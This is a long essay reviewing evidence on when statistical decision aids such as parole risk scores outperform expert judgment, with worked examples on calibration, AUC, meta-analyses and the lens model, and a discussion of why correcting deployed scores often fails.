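# When statistical decision aids outperform experts and when correction after deployment fails

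## The question and the terms it needs

A statistical decision aid is a formula, score or trained model whose prediction people use to make or inform a decision about a case. Banks use these aids to assess loan applicants, as hospitals do with patients and parole boards with prisoners. Since the 1920s researchers have compared the aids' predictions with those of experienced professionals, and the aids have usually done as well or better. People who want to hand more decisions to models cite that record. They often add that once a model is running, its users can find and correct whatever errors it makes, but this claim has had far less scrutiny.

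*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how Pennsylvania decided parole in the late 1970s. Prisoners with a maximum term of two years or more came up for parole halfway through that term. Prison staff made a recommendation, a case analyst did further work on the file, an interviewer met the prisoner and made a final recommendation, and the parole board decided. Between October 1977 and May 1978 the board reached 743 final decisions and granted parole in 84.7% of them. It departed from the interviewer's recommendation only once, so in practice the interviewer decided.

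The interviewers also rated each prisoner's prospects under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault. J. Carroll and colleagues followed the parolees for a year and published the results in 1982. About a quarter had failed by the board's definition, which ranged from a technical breach of the parole terms to a new crime. None of the ratings predicted failure. The best of them correlated with an outcome at 0.06, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. A formula using three facts from the file (type of offence, number of convictions and violations of prison rules in the last year) reached 0.22, which is also weak and accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes. The interviewers' ratings of assault potential correlated at 0.27 with the seriousness of any new crime, while past heroin use, recorded only as yes or no, correlated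 at 0.45.

A board in that position could turn the three facts into a points score and follow the score instead of its interviewers. Louisiana now relies heavily on a risk score in parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica reported in April 2025 that a new state law had removed much of the parole board's power by limiting parole eligibility to prisoners rated low-risk under a scoring system called TIGER. The Louisiana Department of Corrections' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that some prisoners cannot get a parole hearing because of their score.

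The first question is when the score predicts better than an expert. The second is whether the score is correctable. Correctability is the claim that when the score is wrong, about one kind of prisoner or about all of them, the people who use it will notice the error, trace it to its cause and repair it in time to matter.

### Gathering facts and combining them

Clinical judgment means combining facts informally, in an expert's head, perhaps after talking the case over with colleagues. The name comes from clinical psychology, but the term also covers the judgments of parole interviewers and loan officers. Mechanical prediction means combining facts by a fixed rule that always gives the same answer for the same facts. The rule need not involve statistics. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the example of a tax credit with fixed income and expense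 thresholds that determine who qualifies. Statistical formulas are mechanical rules based on how often an outcome occurred in past cases. They can be very crude. The formula in Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of Illinois parolees, the earliest known comparison of clinical and mechanical prediction, was just a count of favourable factors.

People who use both clinical judgment and mechanical prediction still have to choose between them when the two disagree, which happens in a sizable share of cases. Grove and Meehl (1996) make this point in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, in reply to professionals, who often say that comparing the methods is needless because they use both. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee, looking at the same file, predicts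 that he will do poorly, the school cannot both admit him and reject him. Under the definitions of the two methods, a board that looks at a score and then makes up its own mind is using clinical judgment. A rule that always averages the score with the interviewer's rating is mechanical, even though half of its input is a human impression.

The historical dispute is about how to combine facts, but people often mistake it for a dispute about which facts are worth having. A psychologist can interpret test scores impressionistically, and a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seemed withdrawn. Grove and Meehl mention a 1941 scale for predicting who would benefit from electroshock therapy. One of its 30 items was the psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and the scale added up even this doubtful item by rule.

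The clearest example in Dawes and colleagues is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn of patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then incurable. Pathologists looked at biopsy slides, rated each on nine features they thought relevant, and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of their nine feature ratings had a modest one. The pathologists had recorded useful information about survival that they mostly failed to use in their overall ratings.

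The line between recording a fact and combining several is not always this sharp. A psychiatrist who reports that a patient's whole manner seems off may be doing either. Dawes and colleagues admit that they cannot always tell which, since nearly every input to a formula has first passed through somebody's perception.

### Meehl's conditions for a fair contest

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set the terms of the comparison in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. On Recht's reading, Meehl's claim for formulas holds under four conditions, and much of the later argument comes from people who left one out.

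The question must have a short list of possible outcomes, as "Will this prisoner break parole within a year?" does. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions such as "What would help this prisoner settle back into his home town?" The facts must also be in a form that a rule can process. This requirement was a severe limit in 1954 but is much less restrictive now that language models can process the text of a medical record.

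Both sides must also have the same facts. Researchers have often broken this condition, nearly always in the expert's favour, by letting the expert see everything the formula uses and also meet the person. If the formula wins despite this disadvantage, as it did in Pennsylvania, the result stands. If the expert wins, the comparison can't show whether the expert combined the facts better or just had more of them.

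Finally, the scoring must cover many cases. An expert may say that a particular prisoner is different, and may be right. Meehl's response was to count how often experts are right when they say so. In his words, "always the actuary will have the final word." But the prisoner is affected by the one decision about him, and a method that is more accurate on average can still be wrong about him in a way that a person who met him would have seen.

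To keep the comparison fair to the expert, Meehl also required that a formula get no credit for chance patterns in the data used to build it. With enough facts and few enough cases, a formula can fit past outcomes closely by chance and then fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. The usual safeguard is to test the formula on new cases. If that isn't possible, researchers can estimate how much of the fit is due to chance. Dawes and colleagues give the squared correlation expected from chance alone as *k*/(*n* − 1), for *k* facts and *n* cases. If the Pennsylvania follow-up covered all of the roughly 630 prisoners whom the board released, three facts unrelated to the outcome would yield about 0.005. The actual formula's squared correlation was 0.22 squared, or about 0.048, which is ten times as much. Chance therefore explains little of the formula's fit, unless the researchers picked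 their three facts from a long list of candidates, in which case the allowance for chance should be larger.

### Base rate, discrimination and calibration

"Better predictor" can mean several things, which an example helps distinguish. Suppose a board releases 100 prisoners and 25 fail within a year, about the same proportion as in Pennsylvania. The base rate, the share of all cases that have the outcome, is then 25%. Two scores, A and B, sort the prisoners into the same three groups but assign different risks to each group.

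| Group | Parolees | Failed | Observed rate | Score A's forecast | Score B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 5 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Middle | 30 | 9 | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| High | 20 | 11 | 55% | 55% | 90% |
| All | 100 | 25 | 25% | 25% | 46% |

Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher score than a random case without it. Pairing each of the 25 parolees who failed with each of the 75 who did not gives 1,875 pairs. In 1,131 of them, the parolee who failed is in the higher group. In another 513, the two are in the same group, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (1,131 + 513/2) / 1,875 = 0.74. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Scores A and B have the same AUC because they put everybody in the same order.

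A score is calibrated when its predicted rates match the observed rates, so that about 30% of the cases given a 30% risk have the outcome. Score A is perfectly calibrated. Score B is far off in every group, and its predictions add up to 46 failures when there were 25. It could still be a sound score built in a state where more parolees failed. A score can also be calibrated but useless for choosing among prisoners, as it would be if it gave all 100 of them a risk of 25%.

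Agencies and vendors like to quote plain accuracy, the share of predictions that come out right, but it means very little without the base rate. Someone who predicted that none of these 100 would fail would be right 75 times. If any forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of failure, Score A is right 77 times, which is barely better. Score B is right 65 times, which is worse than predicting no failures, even though it ranks the cases respectably.

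Louisiana's parole board once relied on a 13-question tool that was 62% accurate, according to an article from Louisiana State University (LSU), which quotes a critic calling it "about a coin flip." LSU says 47% of the state's parolees returned to prison within five years before TIGER. Guessing that nobody would return would therefore have been right 53% of the time, so the old tool was perhaps nine percentage points more accurate than that guess. If the tool had been 62% accurate for Pennsylvania's parolees over one year, the same kind of guess would have been more accurate than the tool.

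### Predictions and decision policies

To decide who goes free, a parole board needs a decision policy, a rule that turns a prediction into an action. Suppose the policy is to refuse parole to anyone with a predicted risk above 50%. With Score A, the board refuses the 20 prisoners in the high group, 9 of whom would have stayed out of trouble. With Score B, it refuses 50 prisoners, 30 of whom would have stayed out of trouble. Both scores rank the prisoners identically, so the miscalibration alone keeps another 30 people in prison, 21 of them needlessly. If the policy were instead to refuse the 20 riskiest prisoners, whatever their predicted risk, the two scores would lead to the same decisions despite Score B's miscalibration.

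The same score can also serve different policies. When LSU described TIGER in 2021, parole officers were using it to decide which parolees to supervise closely and which to check on occasionally. The later law used it to decide which prisoners could get a parole hearing. An overestimate of risk can now deny a prisoner the chance of parole, whereas before it led to some extra visits for a parolee. LSU reported that the share of parolees returning to prison had fallen from 47% to 42%. Even if TIGER caused the entire drop, this would be evidence that the score helps allocate officers' time, and very little evidence that it is good enough to decide who gets a hearing.

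### The correction cycle

The assurance that users can fix a model's errors is older than modern AI. Grove and Meehl gave a version of it to clinicians who worried that a formula from another clinic might not suit their own patients. They advised having a trainee or a supervised clerk tally the formula's hits and misses, reviewing the record after a few hundred cases, and building a new formula locally if the first did poorly. They added, with some justification, that the clinicians who objected were making grave decisions every day without keeping any such tally. Doubts about correcting a formula therefore don't justify relying on an interviewer whose errors nobody counts.

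The tally is one part of a cycle in which people predict, act, record the outcome, compare it with the prediction, and correct the score. Every step can fail in parole decisions. The cycle takes little effort for weather forecasts, because the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains and everyone can see the outcome.

The prediction assumes that future prisoners will resemble those in the old files, but Recht thinks populations change faster than people update their formulas. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome it is tested against, an effect called outcome feedback. For example, close supervision may keep a high-scoring parolee out of trouble, or it may reveal technical violations that nobody would have noticed otherwise.

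Outcomes are most clearly missing for the prisoners whom the board refuses. Pennsylvania turned down about 114 of its 743 prisoners, and nobody learned how they would have behaved on parole during that year. In Louisiana, some prisoners whom the score bars from parole leave later, when the law requires their release for good behaviour. Their outcomes are recorded, but late and under different conditions. Records are incomplete even for prisoners released on time. Dawes and colleagues note that only a small minority of offences are recorded, so the number of failures counted depends partly on who was caught.

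The comparison can go wrong even when the records are perfect. A reviewer who checked only the AUC, for example, would approve Score B. A few hundred cases may also be too few to reveal an error about one kind of prisoner. If 5% of 300 parolees are over 60, that is 15 people, and at a base rate of 25% about four of them would fail, which is too few to learn much from.

Lastly, repair needs someone with the authority to make it. The Louisiana Department of Corrections reports that the parole board now reviews prisoners whom the score has barred from a hearing and who are due for release by law, to see whether special conditions of supervision might help them. The department adds that the review "does not change eligibility for release." If the board became convinced that the score had misjudged a prisoner, it could adjust the conditions of his release, but it would need the legislature to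 change the rule that kept him from a hearing.

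## What comparisons of experts and formulas found

For his 1928 parole study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, including his age, offence, earlier offences and whether he had ever held a job. Burgess used expert opinion to decide which answers were favourable, then counted them without trying to work out which facts mattered most. Grove and Meehl put the sample at 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons. Meehl's 1954 book gives a total of 1,000, which Grove and Meehl call a slip, and Recht's recent account also gives 1,000.

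The count separated the men well at the ends of the scale. Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men into likely successes, likely failures and doubtful cases. (Meehl and Recht mention two psychiatrists, while Grove and Meehl mention three.) Meehl and Recht give different figures for the count's results, which makes it hard to say whether the count or the psychiatrists did better. Meehl's figures appear in the long extracts from his book that Pollock collected in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

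| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count, Meehl's figures | 76% | 69% |
| Burgess's count, Recht's figures | 86% | 51% |

Meehl and Recht probably draw the line between predicted success and predicted failure in different places. Recht draws it at ten favourable facts. With a lower line, only the worst prospects would be labelled failures, so predictions of failure would be right more often, but predictions of success would be right less often because they would include more risky men. Meehl's figures fit this pattern, with the count of favourable facts doing worse than both psychiatrists at predicting success and much better at predicting failure. In Recht's figures, the count equalled or beat both psychiatrists on both kinds of prediction. The psychiatrists also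 had the advantage of skipping doubtful cases, and Burgess didn't report how many there were. Overfitting is not much of a worry, since Burgess fixed the list in advance and fitted no weights.

Sarbin's 1943 study gave the experts far more information. The task was to predict the first-quarter grades of 162 students, 73 men and 89 women, who entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk entered each student's high-school rank and college aptitude score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, divided the same students among themselves. They had those two numbers as well as an interviewer's notes, further aptitude and achievement tests, a test of vocational interests, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about the student's background. Each student then had an interview with the counsellor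 who made the prediction.

Among the women, the equation's predictions correlated with grades at 0.70 and the counsellors' at 0.69. Among the men, the figures were 0.45 and 0.35. Meehl wrote in 1954 that the methods did not differ significantly. In 1996, Grove and Meehl called the men's result a significant advantage for the equation, equal to 8% of the variation in grades (0.45² − 0.35² = 0.08). With only 73 men, a gap of that size could well be due to chance, so the earlier reading is safer. On either reading, the interview and additional documents gave the counsellors no visible advantage over the equation.

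The gap was much wider in Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, the source of the 30-item scale that included a patient's "anal" or "oral" character. Wittman weighted the items by judgment, based on how often earlier studies mentioned them and how much importance those studies gave them. The psychiatric staff made their own predictions at a conference before treatment. Afterwards, staff met and placed each of 343 patients in one of five categories, from remission to unimproved. The scale correctly predicted 90% of the remissions and the psychiatrists 52%. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%.

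Across all five categories, weighted by number of patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time. The psychiatrists were right about 45% of the time, barely better than the 41% that predicting "unimproved" for every patient would have achieved. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's earlier predictions influenced their later judgments of how patients had done, which would have favoured the psychiatrists. An accuracy of 81% is surprisingly high for a five-way prediction from such impressionistic items, and results that high are not typical of later studies.

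### Meehl's review of 1954

Meehl found between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more so. Cremieux's blog post *The Holistic Judgment Conceit* gives the breakdown as 11 studies in favour of formulas, 8 ties and 1 in favour of clinicians. The exception, a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, contained a statistical error, and Grove and Meehl say it should have counted as a tie.

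Many of the results were close. In 1936 Henry Chauncey compared predictions of first-year grades for 100 Harvard students. Three members of the dean's office, working independently, used school rank, examination scores, letters of recommendation and the student's own statement. An equation used only the rank and scores. The correlations between predicted and actual grades were all in the 0.60s, and the equation's was the second highest. In a larger study by Melton, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen after interviewing them for up to an hour. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and three were more accurate, but not significantly.

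Meehl was more cautious than many people who cite him. Nearly every study was about predicting success in school or training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis. Researchers often reported little about how skilled their experts were, and only five studies scored the experts individually, so there was no good way to tell whether some clinicians could reliably do better than an equation. The best clinician in a single study may just have been lucky, so finding out would require following the same clinicians over time. Some studies also tested equations on the same cases they had used to set the weights. Meehl thought the evidence did not yet justify Sarbin's sweeping conclusion in favour of formulas.

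### How Grove and colleagues scored 136 studies

Four decades later there were enough studies for a meta-analysis, which pools results to estimate the size of an effect. William Grove and four colleagues looked for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared at least one human prediction with at least one mechanical prediction about health or behaviour. They found 136 studies, with 617 comparisons. The outcomes included medical diagnoses, parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms, and the people making the predictions ranged from those with no relevant experience to medical specialists. Grove and Meehl summarised the results in 1996, and *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reported them in full.

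Their rules for excluding studies were mostly sensible. They dropped comparisons in which the two methods had predicted for different people, since an expert who can skip the hard cases will look better than a formula that can't. They also dropped studies in which each side had facts the other lacked. They kept studies in which the expert had all the formula's facts and more, and most studies were of this kind. No study gave the formula more facts than the expert. Finally, they dropped studies that gave no usable numbers, such as those that reported only that the difference wasn't significant, which probably removed some ties.

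Some studies reported accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions and some as correlations, so Grove and colleagues converted everything to a common scale. For percentages they used the arcsine transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For correlations they used a similar stretch called Fisher's z. They then subtracted the expert's figure from the formula's and counted any difference of at least 0.1 as decisive and anything smaller as a tie.

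Grove and Meehl say that a difference of 0.1 corresponds to 60% correct for the formula against 50% for the expert, which is right. The arcsine of √0.60 is 0.886 radians and the arcsine of √0.50 is 0.785, a difference of 0.101. For correlations, the same threshold is roughly 0.57 against 0.50. Some later accounts, including Recht's, give the threshold as five percentage points. But 55% against 50% is a difference of only 0.05 on the arcsine scale, which Grove and colleagues would have called a tie. Five points would be enough only if the expert were already very accurate, as with 96% against 91%. The five-point version therefore makes the formulas' decisive results sound smaller than they were.

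In the 1996 summary, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the expert. In the full report of 2000, the numbers are 63, 65 and 8. A change in the classification of a single study near the threshold could account for the discrepancy. The average study contained four or five comparisons, and the method used to combine them into one figure can change how the study is classified. For the 1996 count, Grove took the median difference between all possible pairs of human and mechanical predictions in a study. If a study's differences were 0.02, 0.09 and 0.25, the median would be 0.09, a tie, but the mean would be 0.12, which favours the formula.

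Other choices in the analysis affect the result more. Across their analyses, Grove and colleagues found the formula substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. The familiar count of 8 studies out of 136 favouring the experts is at the bottom of the second range, so quoting it alone gives only the result most favourable to formulas. Formulas come out ahead eight times as often as experts by that count, and still about twice as often at the least favourable end of both ranges.

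On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Grove and Meehl looked for a pattern in the eight studies where experts did better and found none, either by subject or by profession. They thought the best explanation was a mixture of chance and the extra information the experts often had.

### What changed the result

Experience and years of training made little or no difference to how well experts did against formulas. This fits with separate research on whether clinicians improve with practice. A 2015 meta-analysis by Spengler and Pilipis, cited in the course slides *EBDM session2*, put the effect of experience on accuracy at about 0.15 standard deviations. If clinicians' accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly picked experienced clinician would be more accurate than a randomly picked inexperienced one about 54% of the time. However, studies define experience in quite different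 ways, and a clinician who never finds out how patients fared may have had little chance to learn from twenty years in the job.

The type of formula mattered somewhat. Equations that weighted each fact according to past data did better than plain sums of raw scores. Formulas that let one fact change the meaning of another seemed to do better still, but nearly all of that advantage came from Goldberg's very large 1965 study of a personality test. Without that study, the advantage shrank to about two percentage points.

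Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the facts included an interview, which is the result practitioners find hardest to accept. Cremieux reports that in a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, clinicians' judgments tended to be less accurate when they were given more information. These findings alone prove little about cause, since studies with interviews may differ from studies without them in many other ways. For example, researchers who held interviews may also have chosen harder questions.

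An experiment by Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid is better evidence, because they varied the interview information and kept the task the same. They asked 132 people who made hiring decisions to compare pairs of airline ticketing agents whom an employer had already hired, and predict which one in each pair would get the better rating from a supervisor. Some saw only scores for mental ability and conscientiousness, while others also saw the rating from an unstructured interview. Cremieux reports that the people who saw the interview rating were more confident and less accurate, because they gave a lot of weight to a rating with almost no predictive value. They saw only a number from somebody else's interview, so a good interviewer may still be able to gather useful facts.

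### Later meta-analyses

Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 67 studies from 56 years of research on mental health practitioners' predictions, comparing these only with statistical formulas and not with other mechanical rules. In their most stringent sample, of 48 results, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Recht gives the split as 52% favouring the formula, 38% about equal and 10% favouring the clinician. These results are close to those of Grove and colleagues, though slightly better for clinicians.

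Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), also compared experts with formulas, in hiring and university admissions. They found 25 samples in 17 studies. In many of them, the experts knew the jobs and organisations well and had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The headline finding is that formulas improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%, based on a correlation of 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts, a ratio of 1.57.

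The 0.44 is an estimate of how well the formulas would do if their weights came from unlimited data. An employer who calculates weights from one group of workers and applies them to new applicants will do a bit worse because of overfitting. Kuncel and colleagues also estimated this lower figure, and both are in the table beside the experts' figure.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula, ideal weights | Formula, new applicants | Experts |
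|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For new applicants, the formula's gain in predicting job performance is 43%, and its advantage disappears for two of the five outcomes. The 43% figure is the better estimate for an employer about to build a formula from its own records. An employer that can keep adding data would see a gain somewhere between the two figures.

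The tie on other academic outcomes looks fragile because it depends heavily on a 1964 study of 38 graduate students by Robertson and Hall, in which faculty ratings correlated with achievement at 0.74 and the formula at 0.54. Without that study, the experts' average correlation falls to about 0.38, while the formula's ideal figure stays at about 0.47. But one of the two remaining samples compares a formula's predictions for 111 students with an admissions committee's ratings of only 23. Kuncel and colleagues were less strict than Grove and colleagues about having both methods predict for the same people.

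### Weaknesses in the evidence

Most of this evidence is old. Of the 25 samples in the 2013 review by Kuncel and colleagues, 14 date from 1974 or earlier. The reviews also share studies, so they agree partly because they use the same data. For example, Sarbin's study of 162 freshmen is in Meehl's 1954 review and supplies two of the 25 samples in the 2013 review. An old study can still be sound, and counsellors in 1939 were presumably no worse at combining facts than counsellors are now. But the evidence is more informative about mid-twentieth-century psychiatrists and deans than about a hospital team today.

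Meehl was right to worry about formulas that "predict" the cases used to build them. In one study in his review, skilled readers of social-work files rated several factors from a first interview, and a crude index of those ratings correlated at 0.62 with clients' later progress. When the researchers tried the index on 47 new cases, the correlation fell to 0.52. The same readers' direct predictions of progress were no better than chance. Small samples make the problem worse. In a 1974 thesis by Huck, a formula using six kinds of information correlated with job performance at 0.78 among 35 women, while the assessors' judgments correlated at 0.35. With so few people, a formula using six facts unrelated to performance would be expected to reach about 0.42, based on the allowance for chance that Dawes and colleagues give. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this, so their formula figures fall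 from column to column, but formulas kept their advantage in predicting job performance.

Grove and Meehl also thought it fair to count a tie in the formula's favour, because formulas usually cost less. Counting ties this way puts formulas ahead in 128 of the 136 studies (94%), compared with 47% on accuracy alone. The claim that formulas "almost always beat experts" probably comes from the 94% figure. Grove and Meehl's usual wording, that formulas are "equal or superior", is accurate, and a tie is some evidence for the formula when the expert had met the person and had more information about them. But cost is a separate question from accuracy, and the cost comparison has changed. Paying a clerk to use a table was clearly cheaper than paying a psychiatrist for an afternoon. A hospital that buys a model also has to pay people to check and update it, and none of these studies included that cost.

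An average gain of 10% across outcomes as different as brain damage, bankruptcy and parole is also a poor guide to any one of them. The number of correct predictions depends both on how well a method ranks people and on where it sets the cutoff, as the two versions of Burgess's results show. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between doctors and diagnostic rules mainly to the cutoff. One of them needs less evidence before calling a patient ill, and which is preferable depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

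In criminal justice, where Burgess started, some of the evidence is weaker than its reputation. In 2021 the psychologist Jodi Viljoen and her co-authors searched 15 databases and found nine systematic reviews that compared unstructured judgments of the risk of violence or offending with structured ones, but they noted that none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological problems. Many had no expert predictions and used legal or administrative decisions instead. These are a poor substitute because a parole board may refuse to release a prisoner it expects to behave well if the crime was notorious, and a researcher who treats the refusal as a prediction will count it as a mistake.

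So Viljoen's team planned a new review of direct comparisons only and registered the methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The result, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), covers 31 studies and 45,673 judgments. The tools' total scores predicted both violence and offending of any kind significantly better than unstructured judgment did. This is probably the best current evidence for Burgess's original claim, and it doesn't depend on counting ties in the formula's favor or on treating a board's decision as a forecast.

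The results look different in medicine. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024), a systematic review of 41 studies, compared doctors' forecasts of how patients would fare with those of predictive models. The doctors ranked patients about as well as the models did, and sometimes better. Of the 41 studies, 39 were rated at high risk of bias, so this is weak evidence that doctors are as good as the models, but it is still a reason not to assume that results from parole or university admissions will hold in medicine.

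## Why formulas predict better than experts

Part of the formulas' success follows from arithmetic. Suppose the 20 high-risk parolees from the earlier example, 11 of whom failed, have files containing identical facts. A forecaster who has only the files can't tell these men apart, so he must give them all the same forecast, *p*. The best *p* depends on how the board scores forecasts. A common choice is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, with a failure counted as 1 and a success as 0. Lower scores are better.

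If a share *q* of the group fails, the average works out as:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecast has no effect on the last term, and the term before it is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast is therefore the group's own failure rate, 55%, which scores 0.2475. Score B's forecast of 90% gets 0.37. The same reasoning applies to every other group, so the best possible forecasts are a table of group failure rates. Recht, who bases this argument on Abraham Wald's decision theory of the 1940s, shows that other scoring rules give much the same result. If the board counts only right and wrong predictions, for example, the best choice is to predict failure for all 20 men, because more than half of them fail.

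An interviewer who has met the men will want to distinguish between them. Suppose he gives ten of them a 75% risk and the other ten 35%. If seven of the first ten fail and four of the second ten, he scores 0.2275 and beats the table. If the split is six and five, he scores 0.2675 and loses to it, even though the group he rated riskier did fail more often. He beats the table only if the two groups' failure rates differ by more than 20 percentage points, which is half the gap between his forecasts. So an expert can beat the table only if he knows something that isn't in it and doesn't adjust his forecasts too much because of it.

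The argument assumes that the forecaster knows the group rates, but in practice he has to estimate them from past cases. The most important requirement is therefore that future cases resemble past ones, and they often stop doing so. Recht points out that under Meehl's rules the formula gets the same information as the expert, including any known change in the rates. If the new cases are completely unlike the old ones, the expert has no better basis for a prediction than the formula does.

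There must also be enough past cases in each group. Burgess's 21 facts, scored yes or no, define 2,097,152 possible groups, and he had at most 3,000 parolees, so nearly all the groups would be empty. A usable formula has to add or weight the facts instead. Its forecast for one group can then draw on cases from similar groups, but it will miss some of the true group rates. Nobody with the same facts can beat the true rates on average, but whether a rough formula comes closer to them than an experienced interviewer depends on how people actually combine facts.

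### The lens model

Psychologists have studied this with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s. It treats both the outcome and the expert's judgment as things that depend on the same set of facts, or cues. Researchers fit one weighted sum of the cues to the outcomes and another to the expert's judgments, then compare the two. An equation published in 1964 splits the expert's accuracy into parts:

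achievement = *G* · *R*e · *R*s + *C* · √(1 − *R*e²) · √(1 − *R*s²)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Achievement | Correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes |
| *R*e, predictability | Correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them |
| *R*s, consistency | Correlation between the expert's judgments and the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces them |
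| *G*, matching | Correlation between those two weighted sums, which is high when the expert gives the cues roughly the right weights |
| *C*, unmodelled knowledge | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, which is positive when the expert's departures from his usual weights tend to be in the right direction |

Suppose *R*e is 0.6, *G* is 0.8, *R*s is 0.7 and *C* is 0. The expert's judgments then correlate with the outcomes at 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34. The weighted sum that best reproduces those judgments uses the expert's imperfect weights but applies them consistently, so *R*s becomes 1 and the correlation rises to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A weighted sum with the best weights reaches 0.60. In this example, the expert loses slightly more accuracy from inconsistency than from having the wrong weights.

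The expert could make up the difference through *C*. A copy of his habits leaves out whatever a weighted sum can't reproduce, such as noticing that two facts mean something different together than they do separately, or picking up on a prisoner's manner. With these numbers, he would need a *C* of about 0.25 to equal the copy and about 0.46 to equal the best formula.

"Consistency" is a somewhat unfair name for *R*s, which is low both for an expert who is tired or distracted and for one who steadily follows a subtle rule that isn't a weighted sum. *C* helps tell the two apart, because a subtle rule that worked would raise it.

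### Copies that beat the original

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) provides the clearest demonstration. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. They saw each patient's 11 scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long personality questionnaire. Meehl chose the task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than the individual scores, which should have made the task poorly suited to weighted sums.

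Goldberg modeled each psychologist by fitting a weighted sum of the patients' test scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' true diagnoses. 86% of the psychologists were less accurate than their own models. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical model's at 0.31. The most accurate psychologist reached 0.39, and the best weighted sum of the scores reached 0.46.

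The lens equation shows why the gain was only 0.03. For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*e 0.46, *R*s 0.77 and *C* 0.08. Applying the psychologist's weights with perfect consistency added about 0.07, but discarding the psychologist's unmodelled knowledge subtracted between 0.04 and 0.05. The psychologists did see something in the patterns that a weighted sum missed, but it improved their accuracy less than their inconsistency reduced it.

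The copies also worked on new cases. When Goldberg built them from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 72% still beat the psychologists they imitated. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than copying a typical one. The average correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a copy of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging cancels much of the random error while keeping insights that the judges share, but it requires all 29 psychologists to rate every patient.

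Goldberg meant his method for places with no good record of outcomes, such as a suicide prevention centre that rarely learns what happened to its callers. The centre could build a formula that copies its best clinician's habits without waiting for outcome data. But if the clinicians shared a mistaken belief about what a caller's answers meant, the formula would repeat the mistake on every call, and the centre would not discover it because it had no outcomes to check against.

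One set of psychologists reading one questionnaire is a narrow base. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled lens model results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the 2007 version the average values were:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Achievement of the judges | 0.55 |
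| Matching, *G* | 0.81 |
| Consistency, *R*s | 0.80 |
| Predictability, *R*e | 0.79 |
| Unmodelled knowledge, *C* | 0.05 |
| Estimated achievement of a copy, *G* · *R*e | 0.64 |

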